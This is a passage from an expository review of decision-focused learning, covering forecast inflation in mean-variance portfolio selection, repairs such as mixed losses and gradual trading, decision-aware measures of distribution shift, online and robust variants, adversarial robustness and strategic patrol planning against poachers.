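In the Indian trial, researchers could only roughly estimate how wrong the forecasts were, because they had partial feedback. With stocks, researchers can check every forecast, because each stock's return is public afterwards, whether or not the investor held it.

The usual way to pose the problem is mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. The investor chooses the share of money $w_i$ to put in each stock so as to

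$$\text{maximise } \hat\mu^\top w - \lambda\, w^\top \Sigma w \quad \text{subject to } \sum_i w_i = 1,\;\; w_i \ge 0$$

where $\hat\mu$ holds the forecast returns. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each stock's return varies and how the stocks move together, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The last rule bans short selling, which means selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall in price.

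### Forecasts that move apart

Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, an earlier paper than the one on PEAR, looked at what decision-focused training does to the forecasts in this problem. They used daily returns from 2010 to 2024 for two groups of large American companies, the Dow 30 and the S&P 100. A neural network forecast the next day's returns from the past 60 days. They trained it on a mixture of two losses,

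$$\alpha \cdot \text{decision loss} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{squared error}$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. On the Dow test data, the decision loss fell as $\alpha$ rose, while the forecast error grew and was by far the largest at $\alpha = 1$.

The network overestimated the returns of the stocks that the optimizer chose and underestimated the returns of those it left out, and the gap widened as $\alpha$ increased. Lee and colleagues also tracked the forecast errors for the three stocks with the largest average holdings and the three with the smallest. When the network was trained only for accuracy, the errors for all six moved randomly around zero. When it was trained only on decision quality, it overestimated the returns of the top three by 0.5 to 1.5 throughout the test period and underestimated those of the bottom three by similar amounts. Even if the unit is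 percentage points, these are huge errors for a daily return. A stock that gained 1% every trading day would be worth about 12 times as much after a year.

Decision-focused training also led to portfolios with fewer stocks. If no stock may take more than 10% of the money, the investor needs at least 10 stocks. Under this cap, the decision-trained network's portfolios held exactly 10 at every level of risk aversion, compared with 11.1 to 11.8 on average for the accuracy-trained network. Without a cap, the decision-trained network's portfolios held a single stock, while the accuracy-trained network's grew from 1.4 stocks to 4.0 as risk aversion rose.

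A little inflation is enough to produce this. Suppose two uncorrelated stocks each have a daily volatility of 2%, or a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.0004. The optimizer puts everything in one of them once the gap between their forecasts reaches $2\lambda\sigma^2$, which is 0.08 percentage points a day for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.4 points for $\lambda = 5$. These thresholds are so low that the risk penalty hardly matters when forecasts are wrong by a whole point.

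Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because Lee and colleagues grouped the stocks by the model's own forecasts or by the resulting portfolios, and any noisy forecaster tends to overestimate the stocks it ranks highest. If 30 stocks all have a true average return of zero and the forecasts are pure noise, the highest forecast will be about two standard deviations too high. Spreading the forecasts out makes this effect larger. So finding that forecasts are too high for chosen stocks and too low for excluded ones is nearly the same as finding that they are too spread out. The results for the six individual stocks add to this, because their errors keep the same sign for the whole test period, which suggests that the network ranked nearly the same stocks highest throughout.

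### Where the bias comes from

Lee and colleagues call these biases "features, not flaws", and use them to explain why decision-trained portfolios do better despite less accurate forecasts. Their argument starts from the problem without constraints, where the best portfolio is $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu$. If the true average returns are $\mu$, the gradient of the investor's risk-adjusted return with respect to the forecast is

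$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \hat\mu)$$

This is the forecast error multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. Squared error corrects each stock's forecast separately, but here an error in one stock's forecast also changes the forecasts of stocks that move with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that this tilt produces the bias.

The formula doesn't support that. An inverse covariance matrix turns only a zero error into a zero gradient, so training stops only when $\hat\mu = \mu$. The decision loss in this case is

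$$\frac{1}{4\lambda}(\hat\mu-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu)$$

which is a squared error with different weights, and its only minimum is at the true averages.

However, the tilt can temporarily bias the forecasts. Take two stocks with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, true averages of 1 and 0, and forecasts that both start at 0. The second forecast is already right, but the initial update lowers it because the first forecast is wrong. With small steps, the second forecast falls to about −0.19 and then returns to 0, while the first rises to 1 without overshooting. Stopping training early would leave the second forecast too low, but neither forecast too high.

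Two other papers confirm that the unconstrained problem gives no reason for a lasting bias. Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Integrating prediction in mean-variance portfolio optimization*, worked out the decision-trained coefficients of a linear regression exactly. The coefficients are unbiased if the covariance matrix is right, even when the weights must add up to 1. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan (2020), in *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes*, found that with a single linear constraint and short selling allowed, the best linear model under squared error is also the best one for decisions. They saw little difference between squared error and SPO+ on real portfolio data when short selling was banned.

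With decision training, a wrong covariance matrix biases the forecasts. Suppose an investor with one risky stock uses half its true variance. Given an accurate forecast, the optimizer would buy twice as much as it should, so a decision-trained model learns to forecast half the true return, which cancels the mistake. In Butler and Kwon's simulations, the true returns were linear in the features, but the covariances of the 10 assets were estimated from samples of 50, 100 or 200 observations. With 200, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same results. With 50 or 100, decision training gave lower costs and less accurate forecasts. But this can't explain the bias in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because they used the same estimated matrix in the optimizer and in the loss, so there was no mismatch to cancel.

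That leaves the constraints, the limits of the network and noise. Noise probably matters a lot, because the network is trained on each day's actual returns, not the true averages. On a typical day, the returns of two stocks with 2% volatility differ by two or three percentage points, and a difference of only 0.08 points is enough to fill the portfolio with one of them. The best portfolio in hindsight is therefore almost always as concentrated as the constraints allow, and a flexible network can lower its training loss by copying such portfolios. For the Dow, the network had 1,800 inputs and at most about 3,800 trading days to learn from. The decision loss is also the same for a wrong forecast of 50% as for a wrong forecast of 5% if both lead to the same portfolio, whereas squared error would penalize the first much more.

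Constraints then stop training from correcting the excess. When every chosen stock is at its cap and every other stock is at zero, a small change in the forecasts doesn't affect the portfolio, so the gradient is zero. The same was true of the generator running at full capacity.

The investor's objective is linear in the returns, so forecasts equal to the true averages would lead to the best possible portfolio on average, with or without constraints. A biased forecast can at most match that result. The biases can therefore improve decisions only if the model can't get the averages right, and in that case "feature" is a fair word for some of them. But Lee and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the useful biases from harmless ones or from overfitting.

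### What the decision fixes and what it leaves free

Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, give a more convincing account, which keeps the constraints. They add a trading fee $\kappa$ to the problem and write down its KKT conditions. At the best portfolio there is a cut-off $\nu$ such that

$$\hat r_i - 2\lambda(\Sigma w)_i - \kappa s_i \;\begin{cases} = \nu & \text{if the investor holds stock } i \\ \le \nu & \text{if not}\end{cases}$$

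The left-hand side is each stock's score, which is the forecast return $\hat r_i$ minus the risk that a little more of the stock would add, minus the fee. ($s_i$ is 1 if the investor is buying the stock, −1 if selling it, and between −1 and 1 if leaving it alone.) The optimizer buys the stocks with the highest scores until the added risk brings their scores down to the same level.

The equality and the inequality have very different effects on forecasts. Suppose three uncorrelated stocks are equally risky, there is no fee, and a stock's score falls by 2 percentage points as its share rises from 0% to 100%.

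| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Forecast for C | Portfolio (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | −1% | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| 3% | 2% | −50% | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| 13% | 12% | −1% | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| 5% | 2% | −1% | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 400% | 2% | −1% | 100 / 0 / 0 |

While the investor holds both A and B, the decision fixes the gap between their forecasts at exactly one point but not their level, since adding 10 points to both leaves the decision unchanged. C's forecast can fall without limit, and once the whole portfolio is in A, A's forecast can rise without limit. The same is true of any stock that reaches its cap, where the condition becomes "at least $\nu$". In Lee and colleagues' most concentrated portfolios, every stock was either at its cap or excluded, so the decisions fixed no gap exactly and required only that the chosen stocks' forecasts stay far enough above those of the excluded stocks.

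Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if only one value of it is compatible with the data. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, squared error identifies the average return in each context. The decision loss identifies only the portfolio, and many different forecasts lead to the same portfolio. A restricted model can rule out some of these forecasts, because the same few coefficients have to produce suitable forecasts in every context. That is how Butler and Kwon get a unique answer even when the portfolio weights must add up to 1. But if their regression had a separate intercept for each stock, adding the same amount to all the intercepts would leave every portfolio unchanged.

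Forecasts of risk have the same problem. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (Fonseca, 2026) studies an investor who ignores returns and wants only the lowest risk. For 100 stocks, the covariance matrix has 10,000 entries, 5,050 of them distinct. Fonseca proves that small errors in these entries affect the portfolio through only 99 combinations of them, and the overall scale of the matrix is not one of the 99. For example, with two uncorrelated stocks of variance 1 and 4, the lowest-risk split is 80% and 20%, and it is the same if the forecast variances are 2 and 8. A model trained on this decision could pick the right portfolio and still be wrong by a factor of two about its variance.

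### Inflated forecasts and constant trading

Wang and Hasuike trained a linear model with SPO+, which applies here because the forecasts enter the objective linearly, even though the risk penalty is curved. They tested it from 2020 to 2026 on the Dow stocks and on two sets of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), one spread across broad markets and asset classes and one mostly covering industry sectors. Each month they retrained the model on nine months of data, tuned it on another three, and chose a new portfolio.

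The decision-focused forecasts varied far more than the actual returns or the forecasts of the same model trained for accuracy. Wang and Hasuike conclude that the decision-focused forecasts are better read as scores than as calibrated predictions. A support vector machine also outputs a score, which indicates the side of the boundary a case is on but not the probability that it belongs there.

On the Dow stocks, the optimizer replaced about 95% of the portfolio every month, and raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 50 made no real difference. Inflated forecasts are one reason the fee didn't limit trading. Swapping one stock for another costs 0.5% on the sale and 0.5% on the purchase, so, leaving risk aside, the gap between their forecast returns has to exceed one percentage point to justify the swap. If a model inflates its forecasts tenfold, a gap of just over 0.1 points before inflation is enough.

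But inflation can't be the main cause of the turnover, because the accuracy-trained model replaced about 93% of its portfolio each month. Plain mean-variance optimization on historical average returns, with no forecasting model, replaced only about 25% for the same stocks at $\lambda = 20$. Both models with high turnover re-estimate their forecasts for every stock each month from a short and noisy record. *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation* (Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) reports much lower turnover for SPO+ than for accuracy training, which is evidence against SPO+ itself causing heavy trading. With 48 months of training data, and on a scale where replacing the whole portfolio counts as 2, SPO+ had a turnover of 0.17 on a set of country funds and 0.32 on a set of sector funds, compared with 1.14 and 1.22 for accuracy training.

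The evidence on profits is just as mixed. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the annual return (strictly, the return above that of a safe asset) divided by its volatility. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (Wang and Hasuike, 2026), a study from a few months earlier, reports a ratio of 0.785 for SPO+ on American ETFs, against 0.659 for accuracy training. SPO+ occasionally put most of the money in one fund, and adding a penalty on large holdings to a version that allowed for fees lowered the ratio from 0.715 to 0.550. In the later study, at $\lambda = 20$, SPO+ beat accuracy training on the broad funds but did worse on the Dow stocks and the sector funds.

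### Repairs

The simplest fix is to keep some squared error in the loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggested this for the two-road example in which their fitted lines looked nothing like the data. If many forecasts lead to the same portfolio, even a small weight on squared error favours the ones nearest the actual returns, so an unrealistic forecast of −50% for an excluded stock now raises the loss. If the model can forecast the true averages, adding squared error doesn't make the decisions worse in the long run, because those averages minimise both losses.

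Lee and colleagues found that mixtures often gave the best portfolios as well. These are the Sharpe ratios for $\lambda = 1$:

| Weight on the decision loss | Dow 30 | S&P 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| 0.75 | 1.31 | 0.80 |
| 1 (decisions only) | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Across the two groups of stocks and four levels of risk aversion, an intermediate weight was best in six of the eight cases, and pure decision training was best in the other two. The best weight varied between 0.25 and 1 with no obvious pattern, and on the S&P 100 at the lowest risk aversion, weights of 0.5 and 0.75 did worse than accuracy training. Even with four years of returns, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, as large as many of the differences in the table.

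Some of the same researchers describe another problem with a fixed weight in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025). The decision loss is nearly flat, so its gradient is small. In an advertising problem, the gradient of the squared error was typically 10 to 1,000 times as large, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. Adding them can make decisions worse. For example, suppose the squared-error gradient is (100, 0) and the decision gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (99.4, 0.8), and a small gradient descent step using this sum increases the decision loss.

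Jeon and colleagues scale both gradients to length 1 before adding them. In the example this gives (1, 0) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8), a direction that improves both losses. They then set the step length from the geometric mean of the gradients' original lengths. One version keeps this balance throughout training, and another gradually reduces the influence of accuracy.

The gain on portfolios was tiny. On a scale where 0 is a perfect portfolio and 1 is a deliberately bad one, accuracy training scored 0.515, pure decision training 0.517 and both versions of the guided method 0.504, with standard errors of 0.011 to 0.017. The best fixed mixture of the two losses gave the decision loss a weight of only 1% and scored 0.509. All the methods scored about halfway between perfect and bad, which shows how little could be predicted from these data. On the advertising problem, where the features were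 more informative, accuracy training scored 0.425, pure decision training 0.163 and the guided versions about 0.10.

Nosaka and colleagues instead keep the model close to a reference by penalizing the distance between its coefficients and those of a model that is quick to fit, such as an ordinary regression. They also keep the ban on short selling during training, which the quickest earlier method dropped. Over ten years of test data, their method had Sharpe ratios of 1.10 on the country funds and 1.14 on the sector funds, compared with 0.79 and 0.63 for accuracy training. Buying and holding an S&P 500 fund, however, would have given a ratio of 1.04. Decision loss was 10% lower on the country funds and 12% lower on the sector funds than with accuracy training. The penalty improved results with both references they tried.

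Wang and Hasuike leave the training unchanged and alter what comes after it. Clipping cuts every forecast off at plus or minus 10%. Rescaling stretches or squeezes each month's forecasts so that the lowest becomes −10% and the highest 10%. If the forecasts are 60%, 40% and −80%, clipping gives 10%, 10% and −10%, so the first two stocks tie and the optimizer divides the money between them according to risk. Rescaling gives 10%, 7.1% and −10%, which keeps the order. A third repair, gradual trading, starts from equal holdings and moves only a tenth of the way to the optimizer's portfolio each month. The results for the Dow stocks at $\lambda = 20$ were:

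| Version | Monthly turnover | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+, no repair | 96% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.01 |
| Clipped | 57% | −0.4% | 18% | −0.02 |
| Rescaled | 95% | −2.7% | 30% | −0.09 |
| Gradual trading | 10% | 12.5% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Clipped, gradual trading | 6% | 8.5% | 18% | 0.48 |
| Rescaled, gradual trading | 9% | 14.2% | 21% | 0.69 |
| Accuracy-trained, no repair | 93% | 2.6% | 29% | 0.09 |
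| Historical averages, no model | 25% | 3.8% | 18% | 0.21 |

Rescaling brought the forecasts into a believable range and left turnover almost unchanged. That fits the view that the order of the stocks and the relative gaps between their forecasts drive the decisions. The believable range doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated, because rescaling gives them the same spread in months when the model has no predictive power as in months when it has a lot.

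Nearly all the improvement comes from gradual trading and may have little to do with the forecasts. With trading costs of 0.5% on every sale and purchase, cutting turnover from 96% to 10% would save about 10 percentage points a year, most of the 12-point rise in return. Gradual trading also starts with the money split equally among all the stocks and spreads it over many months' choices. Wang and Hasuike didn't apply gradual trading to the accuracy-trained model or compare it with keeping the money equally split, so their test can't show whether the decision-trained scores added anything.

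### Reading such a forecast

An analyst who reads these forecasts as ordinary return predictions could badly misjudge the size of the returns, because a forecast of 40% for next month may mean only that the stock belongs in the portfolio. The sign can also mislead. An investor who must invest all the money makes the same choice from forecasts of −1% and −2% as from 13% and 12%. A large gap between the forecasts for two stocks does not indicate high confidence about which will do better.

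The mistakes become expensive if the analyst changes the rules. In the example with three stocks, forecasts of −1% and −50% for C led to the same portfolio while short selling was banned, so the original training would not have favoured either forecast. Without the ban, the optimizer sells C short for 83% of the investor's capital if the forecast is −1%, and for 17 times the capital if it is −50%.

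Even the order of the forecasts isn't a reliable ranking of the stocks, because the optimizer ranks stocks after subtracting risk and fees. It may leave out a stock with a high forecast because that stock moves with others in the portfolio. The forecasts are a reliable guide only to what the optimizer would do with them, under the risk penalty, fees and limits used in training.

An analyst can detect the problem by fitting a line that predicts actual returns from past forecasts. For a calibrated forecast, the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.02, a stock whose forecast is 50 points higher than another's has tended to return 1 point more. The fitted line also converts the forecasts into rough estimates of returns, but giving those estimates to the optimizer would change the portfolio, because the risk penalty and the fees would matter again.

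## Changed conditions and tampered data

The decision problem can change after training, as when a ban on short selling is lifted in the portfolio example. The data can also drift from what the model learned, someone can tamper with them, and other people can react to the decisions.

### A new decision problem

In the two-road example, suppose roadworks raise the cost of the fixed road from 1 to 3, while the uncertain road still costs 1.2. The driver should now take the uncertain road.

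| Forecast for the uncertain road | Decision loss, fixed road at 1 | Decision loss, fixed road at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The forecast of 5.0 was harmless before, but it now leads the driver to take the wrong road, at an extra cost of 1.8. The forecast of 0.9 now leads to no extra cost. Training on the old decision loss only pushed the forecast above 1, so it did nothing to keep the forecast below 3.

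Fitted lines have the same problem. In the curved-cost example, where the second road costs $x^2$, any rising line through (1, 1) led to perfect decisions. When the fixed road's cost is 3, the driver should switch at $x = 1.73$. A driver using the most accurate of those lines switches at 1.28 and loses 0.04 per trip on average. A driver using a line through the same point with a slope of 0.5 switches at 5 and loses 3.8. The least-squares line did worse than both before the roadworks, but a driver using it now switches at 1.71 and loses almost nothing, partly by luck, because the line happens to be accurate near that point.

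In their paper on PEAR, Lee and colleagues changed the constraints on three problems after training. In the routing problem, they swapped the trip's start and end points across the grid. The older decision-focused methods did far worse than before, and squared error held up best, probably because it gives every road equal weight, whereas decision-focused training concentrates on the roads that mattered for the old trip. When they allowed short selling in the portfolio problem, squared error again held up best, though the gaps between methods were smaller.

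It lost this advantage on a knapsack problem when Lee and colleagues cut the capacity by 40%. They suggest that packing depends mainly on how the items rank, that decision training learns this ranking well, and that a good ranking is still useful when the knapsack shrinks. PEAR degraded less than the other decision-focused methods on all three problems.

### Which shifts in the data matter

Sometimes the decision problem stays the same but the costs no longer behave as they did in the training data. Standard measures of such a shift can be misleading. Suppose the $x^2$ road costs 5 more on every day when $x$ is above 1. The fixed road, which costs 1, was already the right choice on those days, so the best decisions don't change.

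The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how likely each outcome is under the two distributions. Here it is infinite, because costs between 1 and 6 used to occur and now never do. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 4.4, because costs have moved by 5 on seven-eighths of the days.

For linear problems, the Wasserstein distance mainly causes false alarms. A tiny shift can change the best decision but make little difference to the result. If the uncertain road's cost falls from 1.05 to 0.95, for example, a driver who stays on the other road, with a cost of 1, loses only 0.05. Liu's limit on the loss from a forecast error also applies to shifts, so a small shift can do only limited harm.

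The tutorial by Liu describes an alternative that measures the shift by its effect on decisions:

$$W(\mu,\nu) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(c,\,c')\sim\gamma}\big[\ell(c, c')\big]$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the old and new distributions of costs, and $\gamma$ is a way of pairing old costs with new ones. The decision loss $\ell(c,c')$ comes from making the best decision for $c$ when the costs turn out to be $c'$. Liu calls the result optimistic because it uses the pairing with the lowest average loss, while a pessimistic version uses the pairing with the highest.

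For example, say the uncertain road used to cost 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and now costs 0.5 or 2.0. If we pair the old low cost with the new low cost and the old high cost with the new high cost, the old decision is always right, so the optimistic distance is zero. Pairing low with high gives the pessimistic distance, 0.75. Pairing at random gives 0.375.

The optimistic distance can miss a harmful shift. Suppose the road cost 0.8 on dry days and 1.2 on wet days, and the two costs then swap. If half the days are wet, the overall distribution of costs doesn't change, so the optimistic distance is zero. But a driver who still relies on the old weather pattern now picks the wrong road every day and loses 0.2 each time. The pessimistic distance is 0.2, but it would also be 0.2 if nothing had changed. To detect this shift, the planner has to compare the old and new costs separately for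 wet and dry days.

In *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026), Suhan Liu and Mo Liu find that, for linear programs, the number of unknown costs doesn't affect how fast the error in estimating the optimistic distance shrinks with more data. For many classical distances, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ samples and $d$ unknown costs, so halving it on a grid with 40 roads would take about a trillion times as much data.

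Even a shift that raises costs may not require a new decision. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a city with two police districts. The boundary between the districts can stay the same if demand for police grows evenly everywhere, but it may need to move if demand moves from one neighbourhood to another.

The RADAR test estimates how much the city would gain by replacing the current boundary with the best one for the new conditions. Because an analyst may not know how the city weighed response times against officers' workloads, RADAR first finds the weights that make the current boundary look best on the old data. It then splits the new data in two, using one half to find a better boundary and the other to compare it with the current one. Using the same data for both steps would exaggerate the gain.

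RADAR recommends a change if the gain exceeds a chosen tolerance by more than chance would explain. For example, suppose the gain averages 0.25 over 100 held-out days, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.1. The standard error is 0.05, so the average gain is three standard errors above the tolerance, past the usual threshold of 1.645.

RADAR distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones more reliably than tests that ignore decisions, both in simulated and partly simulated problems and in police-zone planning. It is designed for a decision that stays in place, such as a boundary, not for a model that chooses a new route every day.

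### Learning as conditions change

One way to deal with drift is to keep training the model. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) prove the first guarantees for doing this with the decision loss. In each round, the model makes a forecast from the context, the optimizer chooses a decision, and the planner then learns the cost of every option. The feasible set stays fixed, but the rule that generates the costs can change from round to round.

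Their first method retrains on the whole history after each round, with random noise added to the objective. Over $T$ rounds, its average cost exceeds that of the best single model by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee is of little use if conditions change so much that no single model does well.

The second method takes one gradient step per round, using only the latest costs. Its guarantee compares it with the best model for each round, and the average excess cost is at most of order

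$$\left(\frac{1+P_T}{T}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $P_T$ is the total distance that the best parameters move. If they stop moving after a while, the bound shrinks towards zero. If they keep moving by the same amount every round, it never shrinks, however long training continues. Both guarantees assume that near-ties are rare and that each training step finds nearly the best parameters. The second assumption is demanding because the loss can have many false minima.

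In a simulation with 5,000 rounds, a linear model had to pick the cheapest of several items whose costs followed a very irregular curve. Both methods led to lower average costs than online versions of SPO+ and squared-error training, but had larger forecast errors. The model was badly misspecified, which favours decision-focused training. The simulation was also a weak test of drift, because the rule that generated the costs varied randomly around a fixed centre instead of moving steadily away from it.

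### Preparing for bad outcomes

Another approach is to choose decisions that still work when outcomes are bad. *Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to generate possible outcomes, and the optimizer picks the decision with the lowest average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of them. Suppose one road takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, and another always takes 22. With $\alpha = 1$, all outcomes count, so the first road is better because it averages 20 minutes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, only the worse half counts, so the second road is better because the first takes 30 minutes in that half.

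Past data usually contain only one outcome for each context, which is too little to show how bad the worst outcomes can be. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second model to approximate the true distribution of outcomes, and use it to calculate the decision loss. They prove that the resulting error in the training loss is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the approximate distribution and the true one. If conditions change after training, this distance can grow, which weakens the guarantee.

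Another theorem by Wang and colleagues gives an upper limit on Gen-DFL's advantage over decision-focused methods that forecast a single value. The limit rises with the noise in the data, the number of unknowns and the focus on rare outcomes. They take this to mean that Gen-DFL helps most in such cases, but an upper limit doesn't prove there is any advantage.

The experiments are better evidence. Gen-DFL had the lowest decision loss in 12 of 14 settings, all with very noisy data. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the best achievable cost or value.

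| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, degree 8 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | 21.1 | 22.9 | 19.3 |
| Routes, degree 8 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 13.4 |
| Electricity scheduling | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Hospital beds | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.9 |

These comparisons use $\alpha = 1$, so they measure performance across all outcomes, not just the worst ones. In a separate portfolio test, models trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ did better in the worst outcomes than models trained with $\alpha = 1$. The results support modelling uncertainty, but they don't show that Gen-DFL can withstand drift, because none of the experiments tested models on data from a different process than the training data.

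*3D-Learning* (2026) addresses drift more directly. It attributes the poor performance of decision-focused models on unfamiliar data to training on only the observed distribution. It instead trains for the worst case among a set of plausible distributions, which it builds with a diffusion model.

### Tampered data

Random errors in the data don't clearly favour either kind of training. In Lee and colleagues' route tests at degree 8, multiplying every cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 raised decision loss by similar amounts, from 4.2% to 10.4% for PEAR and from 15.4% to 20.7% for training on squared error.

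An attacker can choose the errors that do the most damage. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) tested trained models by making small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. One attack was designed to increase the forecast error and another to increase the decision loss. Farhat compared ten decision-focused methods with the two-stage pipeline on Warcraft maps, portfolios and knapsack problems.

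All the methods held up fairly well on the maps and portfolios. They differed more on the larger knapsack problem, where the decisions of the two-stage pipeline, the quadratic repair, DBB and I-MLE changed least. On a smaller knapsack problem, DBB and I-MLE held up best. SPO+ held up well against the attack on forecasts but poorly against the attack on decisions.

These results don't show which kind of training is more fragile, because Farhat used only the first attack on the two-stage pipeline. The second attack, the one that hurt SPO+ most, needs a surrogate decision loss, which two-stage training doesn't have.

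Farhat hypothesizes that a model is safest when it makes good decisions from forecasts that are also close to the truth. On the knapsack problems, the forecasts were far from the true values, and the models that had made the best decisions were the most vulnerable to the attack on decisions. This is a reason to worry about inflated forecasts like those in the portfolio experiments. But the pattern comes from only three problems, and Farhat counts a model as robust if its performance changes little, which is an easy standard to meet for a model whose decisions are already poor.

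Someone can also corrupt the records used for training. Farhat describes a 2023 analysis by Johnson-Yu and colleagues in which an adversary shifts the recorded outcomes. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, where one side commits to a move and the other responds. They derive bounds on the quality of the resulting decisions and propose a training method that anticipates the shift. In the two-road example, suppose a rival could have lowered the recorded costs by up to 0.2. If the recorded cost is 0.9, the true cost could be as high as 1.1, so a cautious driver would take the fixed road.

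Schutte and colleagues (2024) deal with chance errors and limited data rather than tampering. One unusual day can make a normally poor route look best, and a model trained on the observed decision loss may learn from that chance result. According to *Generalized Decision Focused Learning under Imprecise Uncertainty* (Shariatmadar, Yorke-Smith and colleagues, 2025), Schutte and colleagues propose three loss functions that come closer to the expected decision loss. These losses improved decisions on new data in routing and scheduling problems without slowing each pass through the data.

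### When other people respond

A patrol changes where poachers go, whereas one driver's choice has little effect on a road's travel time. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study a ranger who forecasts where elephants will be and plans patrols accordingly. The poachers see the plan and, in the worst case, know where the elephants really are. The forecast doesn't affect where the elephants go, so this differs from problems in which a model's decisions change the data it later learns from.

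One of their proofs uses a park with nine cells. Suppose there are three elephants in the middle cell, one in each of six other cells and none in the remaining two. If the poachers go to a cell with $s$ elephants and the ranger patrols it with probability $p$, the ranger's average payoff is $s(2p-1)$.

| Ranger's forecast | Patrol plan | Where the poachers go | Ranger's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
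| Correct | 37% middle, 10.5% in each of the six | any cell with elephants | −0.79 |
| One elephant in every cell | 11% in every cell | middle | −2.33 |
| Nine in the middle, none elsewhere | over 50% in the middle | a cell with one elephant | −1 at worst |

The forecast of nine elephants in the middle is much less accurate than the forecast of one in every cell, but it leads to a better payoff. Handina and colleagues say that this mismatch does not occur when only one party makes decisions. However, the forecasts of 0.9 and 5.0 in the two-road example show the same mismatch with a single driver.

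The poachers' response changes what the model has to learn. Suppose the patrols are optimized for poachers who visit every cell equally often, whatever the ranger does. Every patrol then goes to the middle cell. The correct forecast and the forecast of nine elephants lead to the same plan, so the model only has to learn which cell has the most elephants. Real poachers would avoid the patrols and go to another cell, leaving the ranger with a payoff of −1. A ranger who plans for this has to divide the patrols among the cells. The right division depends on how many more elephants the middle cell has, so the model also has to learn the relative numbers.

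Handina and colleagues also prove that a false forecast can lead to a better outcome than a true one. Their abstract example can be read as two shops that each set a price between 0 and 1. Shop A charges $a$ and earns $b - \tfrac12(a-b)^2$, where $b$ is shop B's price, so A earns more when B's price is high and its own price is close to B's. B always charges $a/2 + 1/4$. If A takes B's price as given, both end up charging 0.5 and A earns 0.5.

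Suppose a forecast wrongly predicts that any price below 0.75 would be disastrous for A. A charges 0.75, B responds with 0.625, and A earns 0.617. Training would favour this false forecast if it took B's response into account, but would favour an accurate forecast if it treated B's price as fixed at 0.5.

The false forecast helps only because A ignores its influence on B when it sets its price. If A knew the truth and planned for B's response, it would charge 1 and earn 0.72. The ranger's optimizer does account for the poachers' response, so no forecast can lead to a better payoff than the true numbers. Decision-focused training can still help the ranger, because no model will get every cell right.

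Small changes to a patrol plan can make an attacker switch targets. For a class of games with many targets, Handina and colleagues prove that about half of all possible plans are very close to such a switch. The gradient of the payoff isn't reliable near these switches, so their best method alternates between training on the payoff and training for accuracy, and keeps a new version of the model only if it does better on held-out data. They tested their methods with simulated attackers, using GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Etosha National Park and passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations.

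| Test | Trained for | Average forecast error | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | accuracy | 0.110 | −0.83 |
| Elephants | accuracy and payoff in turn | 0.458 | −0.17 |
| Subway | accuracy | 0.409 | −13.6 |
| Subway | accuracy and payoff in turn | 0.736 | −12.6 |

The combined method cut the defender's losses by 79% in the elephant test and by about 8% in the subway test. Every model in the comparison used an optimizer that planned for the attackers' response. The results therefore support training on the payoff, but they don't show how much a defender would lose by ignoring that response. The simulated attackers also knew the exact value of every cell. Real poachers have to guess where the elephants are, and the best patrol plan against them could be different.

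## One forecast for many decision-makers

Each model so far served a single decision-maker with known costs. A weather service issues one forecast to thousands of people whose costs differ, and it doesn't know most of those costs, so it can't train the forecast on any one decision.

### The storm warning

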